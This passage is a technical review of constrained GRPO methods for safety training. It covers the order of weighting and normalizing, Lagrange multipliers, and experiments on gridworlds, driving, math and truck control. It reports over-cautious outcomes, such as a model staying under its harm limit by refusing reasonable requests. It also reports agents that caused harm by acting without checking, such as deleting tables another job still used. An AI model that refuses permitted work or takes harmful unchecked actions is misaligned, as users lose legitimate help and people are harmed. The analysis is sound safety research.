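The dual update still counts the harm from these answers. Suppose the model always complies with 12% of the harmful prompts and the budget is 0.10. Even if it learned to refuse all the others, harm would stay at 0.12 and λ would keep rising until it reached its cap. The growing penalty would affect only prompts with mixed groups, where it could make the model too cautious. This is a worst case, since a model that learns to refuse some prompts may also start to refuse similar ones.

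Developers can remove prompts with uniform outcomes from the training set. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) removes them because they contribute no gradient, and Han kept only the prompts with mixed outcomes, which were 130 of 598 harmful candidates. This saves computation, but the budget then applies only to the prompts that remain.

Rare harms are difficult for a different reason. If the model gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the budget is 0.10, the constraint is already satisfied and λ falls toward zero. With a budget of 0.01, λ would rise, but only 15% of groups of eight would contain the mix of harmful and harmless answers needed for the penalty to affect the advantages. Within those groups, GRPO's normalization also limits the effect of a larger penalty. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single harmful answer in a group of G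 approaches −√(G − 1), which is about −2.6 for a group of eight.

They tested this on agents that carry out ordinary tasks in which acting without checking is occasionally disastrous, such as deleting database tables that another job still uses. Checking first prevents the harm but reduces the reward somewhat. Before training, Qwen3-8B caused harm in 91.6% of the episodes that contained a hazard. After plain GRPO, it did so in 99.7%. The rate was 98.6% when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4, and 94.3% when they were multiplied by 8.

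Simple arithmetic suggests that the eightfold penalty should have made checking the better policy on average for a typical task. At the benchmark's median hazard probability of 8% and median harm penalty of 0.70, the increase lowers the expected reward of acting directly by about 0.39. That exceeds the original advantage of acting directly over the best safe approach, which was at most 0.30.

Dong and colleagues also tried GRPO with a multiplier on the harm rate, and harm ended at 99.1%. On a second benchmark, they made hazards more frequent in training and reweighted the episodes to compensate. Harm there was lower with the multiplier than with plain GRPO for Gemma-3-4B (67.6% versus 98.6%) and OLMo-3-7B (71.5% versus 86.1%), but higher for Qwen3-8B (91.4% versus 86.3%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

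## Constrained GRPO: the order of weighting and normalizing

Girgis and colleagues published Constrained GRPO in February 2026 and later revised it. Their method gives GRPO a limit and a multiplier, λ, for each rule the model should follow. The main design choice is whether to weight or normalize first. A developer can combine reward and cost using λ and then normalize the total within the group (weight-then-normalize, or "scalarized rewards" in the paper), or normalize reward and cost separately and then combine them using λ (normalize-then-weight, or "scalarized advantages"). Girgis and colleagues argue for normalize-then-weight because, in the other order, a multiplier's effect depends on how much the scores vary within each group.

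### Rules as yes/no costs

Constrained GRPO takes its yes/no costs, called indicator costs, from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained agents to navigate video-game environments. The average of an indicator cost is a violation rate, so the developer can choose a limit before training.

With costs on other scales, developers may first have to train without a constraint to see what range the costs fall in. Indicator costs also make it easy to require a behavior by limiting how often it is absent. To make an agent look at a marker at least 90% of the time, the developer counts the steps on which it looks away and limits them to 10% of all steps.

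However, a yes/no cost treats all violations alike. A vague hint about how to pick a lock and full instructions for making a weapon would both count as 1. A developer who cares about the difference would need separate costs with separate limits.

*Direct Behavior Specification* also reports a grid search over penalties, which gives some evidence that fixed weights are hard to choose. With two rules, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that followed both rules and performed its task well. With three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

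### Multipliers that add up to one

Constrained GRPO also takes its multipliers from the 2021 work. Training adjusts an unrestricted number z for the reward and for each cost, and a softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The sum includes the reward, whose weight is λ_R, and all the costs. When a rule's violation rate is above its limit, the dual update raises that rule's z, which raises its weight and lowers all the others in proportion.

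With one cost, the λ of the earlier sections is λ_C/λ_R, the penalty per unit of reward. Reward and cost weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to λ = 0.25, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 to λ = 9. Because the weights sum to 1, λ_R = 1/(1 + λ) and λ_C = λ/(1 + λ), which are the weights Safe RLHF gets by dividing its update by 1 + λ. The softmax extends this scaling to any number of costs.

The weights are bounded because some rules take a long time to learn. While the agent is still violating such a rule, an ordinary multiplier keeps growing, and the policy updates grow with it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* tested this by imposing an impossible rule for 7.5 million steps, then replacing it with a feasible one for 2.5 million. The agent with ordinary multipliers made increasingly large updates until its performance collapsed, while the agent with softmax weights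 stayed stable.

The drawback is that the reward gets only the weight that the constraints leave over. If one constraint can't be met, its weight approaches 1, and the model stops learning to do the task or meet the other constraints. Girgis and colleagues list this among their method's limitations. As a partial remedy, the 2021 work suggests making task success a constraint too, so that it can compete for weight.

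### The two advantages

One round of Constrained GRPO goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt, and give each a reward R and a cost C of 0 or 1 for every rule.
2. Normalize the rewards within the group, and do the same for each cost.
3. Combine the normalized values using the current weights to get each answer's advantage.
4. Update the policy with GRPO's usual clipped objective.
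5. Compare the violation rates with their limits and adjust the z values.

Weight-then-normalize swaps steps 2 and 3. To see what this changes, take a single cost and write σ_R and σ_C for the standard deviations of the rewards and costs in the group. Let Z_R and Z_C be the normalized values, for example Z_C = (C − mean(C))/σ_C. Constrained GRPO uses

A = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

Weight-then-normalize first computes a combined score S = λ_R R − λ_C C, which has its own standard deviation σ_S. Subtracting the mean of S and dividing by σ_S gives

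A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λ_C σ_C/σ_S) Z_C

Girgis and colleagues call the terms in brackets effective weights. The developer or the dual update chooses λ_C, but the normalized cost gets a weight of λ_C σ_C/σ_S, which also depends on the other answers in the group. The denominator depends on how reward and cost vary together:

σ_S² = λ_R² σ_R² + λ_C² σ_C² − 2 λ_R λ_C Cov(R, C)

The covariance Cov(R, C) is positive when the harmful answers are also the more helpful ones, as they often are when the user asks for something harmful.

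### A group of four answers

Suppose a model gives four answers to a prompt, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Only the first answer is harmful, so the costs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is about 0.22 for the rewards and about 0.43 for the costs.

With weights of 0.8 on the reward and 0.2 on the cost, the combined scores are 0.52, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.24, and σ_S is about 0.125. The effective weights under weight-then-normalize are therefore about 1.44 for the reward and 0.70 for the cost. The table gives the resulting advantages and those for weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

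| Answer | Reward | Cost | 0.8/0.2, weight first | 0.8/0.2, normalize first | 0.6/0.4, weight first | 0.6/0.4, normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 | −1.10 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.73 | −0.57 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the harmful answer ranks second under weight-then-normalize and first under normalize-then-weight. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, weight-then-normalize ranks it last and gives it a strongly negative advantage. Normalize-then-weight ranks it second and still gives it a slightly positive advantage, so training would make it a little more likely.

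In this group, the order that Girgis and colleagues recommend is the more lenient one. The costs vary about twice as much as the rewards, and normalizing the two separately removes the extra influence that this spread would give the costs. In other groups, the same order can be stricter. If one answer in a group of 16 is harmful, σ_C is about 0.24. If the rewards in that group have a standard deviation of 0.5, normalize-then-weight roughly doubles the influence of the cost relative to the reward.

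Leniency at a given weight matters less in a constrained run than in a fixed-weight run, because the dual update keeps raising λ_C as long as violations exceed the limit. In the example, the harmful answer's advantage turns negative once λ_C passes about 0.29 under weight-then-normalize and about 0.44 under normalize-then-weight. A working dual update could reach either value, but it needs each increase in λ_C to have a reasonably predictable effect.

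Normalize-then-weight does better on this count. The next table continues the example with larger cost weights.

| λ_R / λ_C | Effective reward weight, weight first | Effective cost weight, weight first | Advantage of harmful answer, weight first | Advantage of harmful answer, normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 1.22 | 1.58 | −1.10 | 0.11 |
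| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.31 | −1.66 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.14 | 1.11 | −1.72 | −1.12 |

Under normalize-then-weight, each increase of 0.2 in λ_C lowers the harmful answer's advantage by 0.61. Under weight-then-normalize, the first increase lowers it by 1.82 and the last by only 0.06, and the effective cost weight falls from 1.58 to 1.11 as λ_C doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The harmful answer's advantage in this order can't go below −√3 (about −1.73), the floor of −√(G − 1) that Dong and colleagues found for a single harmful answer in a group of G.

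### The shared denominator

Girgis and colleagues prove a general result about how the policy gradient responds when one multiplier changes. For a given group, let N_j be component j's contribution to the gradient before any scaling. This is the group average of each answer's deviation from the mean on that component, multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. Under weight-then-normalize, the whole gradient is g = D/σ_S, where D = λ_R N_R − Σ λ_k N_k combines the reward and all the costs. Its sensitivity to one multiplier is

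∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + (D/σ_S³) · Cov(S, C_k)

Under normalize-then-weight, it is

∂g/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_{C_k}

The first term in the upper formula is the intended effect, in which a higher multiplier penalizes its own violation more strongly. The second term appears because λ_k also changes σ_S, the shared denominator. This term contains D, so changing one multiplier also rescales the reward and every other cost. Girgis and colleagues call this shared-denominator coupling. The lower formula has no such term because each component has its own denominator, which does not depend on λ.

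The extra term can be positive or negative. If harmful answers have above-average combined scores, raising their multiplier brings the scores closer together, so σ_S shrinks and every component gets a larger effective weight. Once harmful answers score below average, raising the multiplier spreads the scores out and shrinks every effective weight. In the example, with the reward's raw weight fixed at 1, raising λ_C from 0 to 0.4 increases the reward's effective weight from 1 to 1.58, and raising λ_C further to 2 reduces it to 0.32.

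The complete theorem also accounts for the softmax. Raising z_k changes all the weights at once, so the sensitivity to z_k is

λ_k (∂g/∂λ_k − Σ_j λ_j ∂g/∂λ_j)

where the sum covers the reward and all the costs. Under weight-then-normalize the sum is zero, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Under normalize-then-weight it isn't zero, so raising one cost's z still reduces the influence of the reward and the other costs. That coupling is deliberate, since the weights have to add up to 1, and it doesn't depend on the answers in the group.

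The theorem holds for one fixed group of answers. It shows that a multiplier has side effects under weight-then-normalize, but doesn't establish that they harm training. Within a single group, dividing by σ_S scales the reward and all the costs equally, so their relative weights stay as the developer set them. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) starts from this fact to argue for weighting before normalizing, the opposite of Constrained GRPO's order.

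Weight-then-normalize causes trouble across groups because each group has its own σ_S. Suppose none of the four answers in another group is harmful, the rewards are again 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the dual update has pushed the weight on the reward down to 0.01. The combined scores are now 0.009, 0.007, 0.005 and 0.003, but weight-then-normalize stretches them back to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if the reward had a weight of 1. Normalize-then-weight gives 0.013, 0.004, −0.004 and −0.013. Weight-then-normalize cancels the weight of any component that is the only one varying in a group, so a cost with a tiny weight also counts in full when all the answers have the same reward.

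### What normalize-then-weight changes

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their own order doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian either. The Lagrangian weights raw reward and raw cost in the ratio λ_R to λ_C. Normalizing them separately changes that ratio to λ_R/σ_R to λ_C/σ_C. In the worked example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 should make a harmful answer lose 0.25 points for each point of reward, but after separate normalization it loses only 0.13.

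If a model breaks a yes/no rule on a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of the cost in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Separate normalization divides the gradient of p by this number, so the policy update minimizes 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 7.1 at p = 0.02. Cutting the violation rate from 2% to 1% on one prompt therefore lowers the objective much more than cutting it from 50% to 49% on another. Small groups limit this effect. In a group of eight, the lowest nonzero violation rate that can be observed is 1/8, where the slope is about 3.

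The dual update still compares the raw violation rate with the limit, so a run whose weights settle between the extremes meets the limit on the training data with either order. Many policies meet the limit, and the distortion affects which of these training reaches, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

Normalize-then-weight also changes the size of the updates. Weight-then-normalize always produces advantages with a standard deviation of 1. In the example, normalize-then-weight produces a standard deviation of 0.66 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.38 at 0.6 and 0.4, because the harmful answer is also the most helpful one and the two normalized terms partly cancel. The KL penalty is computed outside the group comparison, so it doesn't shrink with the advantages. It therefore holds the model closer to its starting point on prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, which are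 the prompts the safety constraint is meant to address.

### Lava and batteries

The first experiment uses a 10 × 10 grid. The agent starts on a random square and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a random goal within 80 steps. A fifth of the squares are lava, and stepping on one counts as a violation. The agent also has a battery that loses 5% of its charge at each step, and letting it fall below 10% is another violation. The agent has to stay where it is to recharge.

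Girgis and colleagues first trained agents with fixed weights, using groups of eight episodes. They tried lava weights from 0 to 1 and battery weights of 0 and 0.1. Under weight-then-normalize, a lava weight of only 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum, and larger weights added little. Adding the battery penalty didn't change how the agent treated lava. Under normalize-then-weight, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often.

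The shared denominator could plausibly explain the effect of the 0.01 weight. Early in training, many groups probably contained no episode that reached the goal, and late in training many probably contained only successes. In both cases, lava is the main difference between episodes, and weight-then-normalize scales it up to full size.

The next experiment replaced the fixed weights with multipliers and set both violation limits at 1%. Each method had five runs of 512,000 episodes, each with a different random seed. Weight-then-normalize pushed both violation rates almost to zero early on and kept them there, although the multipliers were small. Normalize-then-weight let the rates rise toward the limits. It used the permitted violations to reach the goal more often, and its results varied less between runs. Under weight-then-normalize, the effective weights were larger than the multipliers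 and much noisier. Around 150,000 steps into training, lava and the goal swapped places in order of importance.

Weight-then-normalize stayed further below both limits here, so a developer who only checked for violations would have preferred it, but it failed by being too cautious. The pattern also appeared when lava was the only constraint, and when the battery limit was 10% instead of 1%. The equivalent in chat would be a model that stays far below its harm limit by refusing reasonable requests.

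### Driving

The second experiment is closer to a real application and uses NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. Girgis and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small model that takes images and text, write a path for the next four seconds as text. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, then used about 11,000 held-out scenes for reinforcement learning, with groups of 16.

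The car had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area, and drive in the right direction, and it could break each of these rules in at most 1% of scenes. The reward combined progress along the route with comfort, lane keeping and the time left before a possible collision. The benchmark's main metric, EPDMS, runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies a similar average by the rule scores, so breaking one rule can reduce a scene's score to zero. Stage 1 of the test uses ordinary scenes, and stage 2 starts the car from a bad position or angle that it has to correct.

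| Training | EPDMS, stage 1 | EPDMS, stage 2 | Drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| GRPO with EPDMS as the reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Equal fixed weights, weight first | 0.445 | 0.347 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalize first | 0.490 | 0.370 | 0.661 | 0.954 |
| Tuned fixed weights, weight first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 0.643 | 0.967 |
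| Tuned fixed weights, normalize first | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Multipliers, weight first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.887 | 0.868 |
| Multipliers, normalize first | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

Normalizing first gave the higher EPDMS in all six comparisons, but using multipliers made a bigger difference than the order. In stage 1, replacing tuned fixed weights with multipliers raised the score by 0.28 when weighting first and by 0.15 when normalizing first. With multipliers in place, normalizing first raised it by 0.03 in stage 1 and 0.08 in stage 2. Every run without multipliers scored below the imitation model it started from. The tuned weights put 0.8 on the drivable area, so these runs didn't fail simply because the designers had neglected that rule.

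Neither constrained model met all its limits on the test scenes. The target for each rule was 99% compliance, but the better model stayed on the drivable area in 92.8% of ordinary scenes and avoided at-fault collisions in 95.7%. It also made less progress than the imitation model, so some of its safety came from more cautious driving.

The training records show a failure that looks like the reverse of the gridworld's. Under weight-then-normalize, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, which left the reward with almost no weight. Yet compliance stayed below 99%, and the car kept learning to make more progress. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the bias toward high-variance components. Comparing groups suggests a more specific cause. When all 16 paths in a group stay on the road, or all leave it, only the reward varies, and weight-then-normalize restores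 it to full strength however small its weight is. The same effect made a tiny lava penalty dominate in the gridworld, and here it would have kept the car learning from a progress reward with almost no weight.

Under normalize-then-weight, compliance with the drivable-area rule improved within about 1,000 steps, while progress fell as its weight fell. Around step 2,500, the car started causing more collisions. The collision multiplier then rose sharply, which reduced the weight on the drivable-area rule, but by then the car was complying with that rule better.

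The revised paper also compares Constrained GRPO with PPO-Lagrangian, the kind of training Safe RLHF used. Unlike Constrained GRPO, PPO-Lagrangian required a second 3B network as a critic, with separate outputs for the reward and each rule, and 200 warm-up steps to train that critic before the policy could start learning.

### Grade-school mathematics

The third experiment is the only one with ordinary text. Girgis and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Two rules required answers in the right format and with a valid integer as the result, each at least 99% of the time. A third constraint required the answers to be correct, at a rate that depended on the size of the model:

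| Model size | Required format | Required valid integer | Required correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99% | 99% | 75% |
| 3B | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 7B | 99% | 99% | 95% |

This follows the 2021 idea of making task success a constraint. All the models met their limits on the training problems. On the test problems, performance shifted slightly for both Constrained GRPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

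The result shows that the method works on language models of several sizes, but it is not a demanding test of how well the method enforces limits. The team set the required accuracy according to what each model could do, because no policy can meet a limit that is too strict. An operator who wants at most 1% harmful answers can't relax that number to suit the model.

The violations in the three experiments are lava squares, driving errors and badly formatted answers, which a simulator or a simple program can detect reliably. Detecting harmful text requires a grader that makes mistakes, and those mistakes affect both the advantages and the dual update. None of the three experiments measures harmful text, so their evidence for normalizing first applies there only if the result holds despite grading errors. Han later tested both orders on harmful requests.

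### Separate normalization elsewhere

Two other teams normalize rewards separately without multipliers. *MO-GRPO* does this to give all rewards equal influence. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the final advantage, however widely its scores vary. In a test of English-to-Japanese translation, plain GRPO raised one model's readability score from 0.70 to 0.86 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.62. *MO-GRPO* raised both, to 0.76 and 0.69. Another model trained with plain GRPO learned to maximize readability by not writing in Japanese. Equal influence is a sensible default when nobody has set priorities, but a safety constraint's influence needs to change with the violation rate. The equal-weight driving run that normalizes first uses the same method as *MO-GRPO* and scored 0.490, compared with 0.774 with multipliers.

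*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, addresses a different problem, which is that plain GRPO discards information. If a group has two answers and two yes/no rewards, and one answer earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward separately, as *GDPO* does, doubles that advantage when the answer earns both. *GDPO* then normalizes the combined advantages over the whole batch. This step divides every group's advantages by the same number, so it controls the size of the updates without changing the groups' relative weights.

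Its experiments also test a simpler remedy, the unscaled advantage, which drops the division by the standard deviation. A 1.5B model trained to call software tools produced the required format 76% of the time with plain GRPO and 81% with *GDPO*, averaged over five runs. With the unscaled advantage, the rate was 0%. This evidence comes from one task, where the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without any division, the reward with the larger scale can dominate the other.

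Even with separate normalization, weights may not behave as intended. In mathematics training with a reward for short answers, *GDPO* cut that reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of overlong answers on a competition benchmark changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. A dual update could keep changing the weight, but it might spend many steps in a range where this has little effect and then overshoot.

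*SafeDojo* applies Constrained GRPO's order to robot arms that have to complete a task without hitting obstacles. It trains the robot's control model on videos of imagined futures from a second model, which avoids real collisions during training. The advantage is Z_R − ηZ_C, where η is an ordinary multiplier with no softmax applied. In simulation, the robot completed its task without a collision in 53.25% of trials, compared with 45.00% for the best earlier method. With obstacles in positions not used in training, the two rates were nearly the same, at 49.62% and 49.50%.

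These results are stronger evidence for the whole system than for the multiplier. On one task, fixing η at its starting value of 0.3 lowered the safe success rate from 48% to 46% and raised the overall success rate from 60% to 68%. The choice of starting value had a much larger effect on safe success, which was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, with a step size of 0.05, so η had little chance to move far from its starting value.

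*SafeDojo* also replaces the indicator cost, using the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that a small network predicts along a path, so its budget of 0.2 is not a collision rate. Separate normalization can also exaggerate small differences in such a cost. Two paths with predicted costs of 0.01 and 0.02 get the same normalized costs as two paths with 0.1 and 0.9, although the first two are both far below the budget. At the chosen checkpoint the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

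## The opposite order: preference-conditioned GRPO for control

Rownak and colleagues train controllers for hybrid trucks with preference-conditioned GRPO. They weight the objectives before normalizing, because they find that normalizing each objective separately distorts the weights. Girgis and colleagues recommend the opposite order. Both teams' algebra is sound, but they disagree because they want the weights to do different things.

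### One controller for many trade-offs

The truck runs on a battery that an engine recharges. At each step the controller decides whether to run the engine, how much power to take from it, and how much ammonia to add to the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to remove nitrogen oxides (NOx). The six costs are fuel, battery aging, catalyst aging, NOx emissions, leaked ammonia, and deviation from a target state of the catalyst. The only constraint is that the battery must end the trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge.

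The six costs conflict. For example, lowering NOx takes more ammonia, which ages the catalyst faster. An operator expresses a trade-off as a preference vector w, six non-negative weights that add up to 1. Rownak and colleagues give w to the controller as an input and draw it at random during training, so one network learns many trade-offs that would ordinarily each need their own training run. Each group is 48 simulated trips with the same route and w. The algorithm sums the six costs weighted by w, adds λ times the penalty for missing the charge target, and normalizes the totals across the group at each time step.

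Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) had already tested a single-objective version in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*. That version reached 75.4% sustained feasibility, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier.

### The preference-fidelity proposition

For one group at one time step, let Rᵢ be a trip's return on objective i, R̄ᵢ the group's mean, and sᵢ the group's standard deviation. K is the trip's total from the constraint terms, and s is the standard deviation of everything combined. Proposition 1 has two parts. Weighting first gives

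A = (1/s) · [6 Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) + (K − K̄)]

(The factor of 6 makes equal preferences count as a weight of 1 each.) Normalizing first gives

A = (Σⱼ wⱼ/sⱼ) · Σ w̃ᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ), where w̃ᵢ = (wᵢ/sᵢ) / Σⱼ(wⱼ/sⱼ)

The proof uses the fact that the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. Weighting first therefore subtracts from each objective its mean and then divides everything by one positive number, so the objectives keep the weights w and the constraint keeps its weight relative to them. Normalizing first divides each objective by its own sᵢ, which changes the weights from w to w̃, up to a common positive factor.

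Suppose an operator asks for equal weights on two objectives whose standard deviations are 1 and 4. Normalizing first produces effective weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the standard deviations later become equal, the effective weights change to 0.5 and 0.5, although the operator changed nothing. A corollary shows that each weight can be off by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest. The weights are exact only if all the objectives in use have the same standard deviation, or if there is only one.

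This is the same algebra as the effective multipliers in Constrained GRPO, with a different reference point. Girgis and colleagues measure distortion against weights on standardized scores. Rownak and colleagues measure it against weights on raw costs, and acknowledge that each order preserves one set of weights and distorts the other.

### Results on the truck

The tests covered 32 preferences on six drive cycles (speed profiles of a trip), four of which were in the training set. The table shows how many of the 32 solutions ended inside the charge band, averaged over ten training runs. The baseline is PPO with a multiplier, also conditioned on w. The last column is for seven controllers, each trained with one fixed preference and tested only on that preference.

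| Drive cycle | Preference-conditioned GRPO (of 32) | PPO with a multiplier (of 32) | Fixed preferences (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHDDT | 23.2 | 15.9 | 3 |
| FDDR-1 | 31.7 | 27.9 | 6 |
| HWFET | 31.9 | 25.0 | 5 |
| FDDR-2 | 31.6 | 30.6 | 5 |
| PDMHC (not trained on) | 28.5 | 28.1 | 5 |
| FDDR-3 (not trained on) | 26.7 | 5.1 | 3 |

The PPO baseline handled constraints the same way but had a critic, so this comparison is little evidence about the order of weighting and normalizing. It does show that constraint measurements from training can be misleading. Near the end of training, 99.9% of the baseline's sampled trips met the charge target, slightly more than the 99.7% for GRPO. In the tests, the controllers took their average action instead of sampling, and the baseline failed on most preferences for FDDR-3. A chat model has a similar gap if developers train it on sampled answers but deploy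 it to give its most likely answer.

Only one experiment tests the order. When the team normalized first, the final charge was up to 0.3 percentage points above the band and barely changed with w. This fits the proposition, but it is weak evidence because they trained this variant only once and also moved the constraint penalty into a separately normalized term. The configuration they started from had also already missed the band on a route outside the training set, where the final charge was too low.

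Their dual update also differs from the usual one. It multiplies λ by 1.03 after any violation and by 0.99 otherwise, and keeps λ at or above 30% of its cap. At these rates, λ holds steady when about a quarter of the updates find a violation. Rownak and colleagues prove that if the floor is higher than the multiplier the problem needs, the best policy for the penalized objective satisfies the constraint completely. This suits a constraint with a budget of zero. With a harm budget of 0.10, such a floor could keep pushing harm down after the model had met the budget, making the model too cautious.

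### Preferences and control knobs

In preference-conditioned GRPO, w is the operator's instruction, so if the operator asks for equal weights and the controller learns a ratio of four to one, nothing later in training corrects the mistake. In Constrained GRPO, the developer specifies a violation rate and λ is only the means of reaching it, so the dual update can compensate for a distorted weight. Normalizing first suits Constrained GRPO because it gives λ a consistent meaning in standardized units.

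*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about GRPO with several rewards: the right method depends on what the weights should apply to. If they should apply to the raw rewards, summing before normalizing is correct, at least within each group.

Raw weights are meaningful only if the raw scores share a sensible scale. On the truck, the team divided each cost by a fixed reference value for the vehicle. A learned reward model has no such reference, so a ratio of two points of reward to one of harm may mean very little. *MO-GRPO* proves that with separate normalization, stretching or shifting any reward's scale doesn't change how the answers rank. Neither plain GRPO nor the unscaled advantage has this property.

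Weighting first also preserves the trade-off only within a group, because each group has its own standard deviation. For the truck, costs vary continuously, so groups in which only one cost varies are probably rare. In safety training with yes/no costs, groups with no harmful answers are common. Only the reward varies in those groups, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on the reward.

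A developer can combine the two orders by adding up the parts of the reward with fixed weights, normalizing that total, and normalizing each cost separately. Girgis and colleagues did this in their driving experiment. The proposition implies that this preserves the fixed preferences inside the reward, while the dual update adjusts the weights on the costs.

Olaleye and colleagues' own remedy is to remove the correlation between rewards before adding them. This could be risky for safety, because with two rewards weighted a and b, the one with the smaller weight gets a *negative* weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run that crossed the threshold, the score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Two graders for overlapping kinds of harm could easily be correlated strongly enough to cross it too.

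### How a yes/no cost turns into an arcsine

Normalizing first changes the objective as well as the weights. As with Constrained GRPO, dividing a yes/no cost by its standard deviation makes the policy update minimize 2·arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the probability that the model violates the rule on a prompt. Davis and Recht (2025) did this calculation for correct and incorrect answers in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* It also applies to harmful and harmless answers, though this is reasoning about the algorithm rather than a measured result.

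The arcsine comes from the chain rule. Without the division, the expected cost gradient is (G − 1)/G times the gradient of p. In a large group, the division multiplies it by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine because, as *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) notes, it makes the noise in an observed rate nearly independent of the rate itself. The drawback is that the division amplifies rare violations and rare refusals on prompts where the model almost always complies.

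In a group of eight with one harmful answer, that answer's standardized cost is (7/8)/(√7/8) = √7, or about 2.65, which matches the limit Dong and colleagues found for its advantage. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 0.875. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reports a difference of nearly a factor of 3 for groups of eight, and of up to 10 for groups of 64 to 128.

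Dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of a group with one harmful answer relative to an evenly split group, but the evenly split group still has more weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that a group with k answers of one kind contributes √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the two kinds' average gradients. For a group of eight, that factor is 0.33 with one harmful answer and 0.50 with four. Without the division, the factors are 0.11 and 0.25.

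Small groups weaken the amplification considerably, because most of them contain no violation when p is small. Averaging over all possible groups with Davis and Recht's formula gives these slopes:

| Group size | Slope at p = 0.50 | Slope at p = 0.05 | Slope at p = 0.02 | Ratio of last to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.47 | 2.57 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 3.60 | 1.86 |
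| Large-group limit | 2.00 | 4.59 | 7.14 | 3.57 |

The slope can't exceed √(G − 1), or √7 for groups of eight. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that the arcsine description breaks down near both ends of the violation-rate range, over a span that shrinks as groups grow. For groups of eight, the paper's formula puts the lower boundary at a violation rate of roughly 12%, so most realistic harm budgets fall below it, where the arcsine overstates the effect. With Han's groups of four, the distortion from a yes/no cost nearly disappears.

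Bay and Yearick found a similar gap on mathematics problems. In the large-group limit, the division raises very easy and very hard problems' share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated run with groups of eight, their share was 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it.

Even with weighting first, dividing by the group's standard deviation produces the same arcsine when only the cost varies within the group, and λ cancels out. Han also tests the unscaled advantage, which keeps p itself as the objective.

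### What a settled multiplier guarantees

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer one such rescaling to another when training on correct answers. A sufficiently flexible model reaches the same optimum under all of them, since the best policy always answers correctly. This argument doesn't hold when the harm budget is above zero, because many policies meet the budget and the rescaling influences which one training reaches.

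If λ settles strictly between zero and its cap, the measured average cost must equal the budget with either order, because otherwise the dual update would still be moving λ. The true average also equals the budget if the grader's average is accurate. But nothing guarantees that λ settles, and Rownak and colleagues explicitly make no claim that their policy and multiplier converge together.

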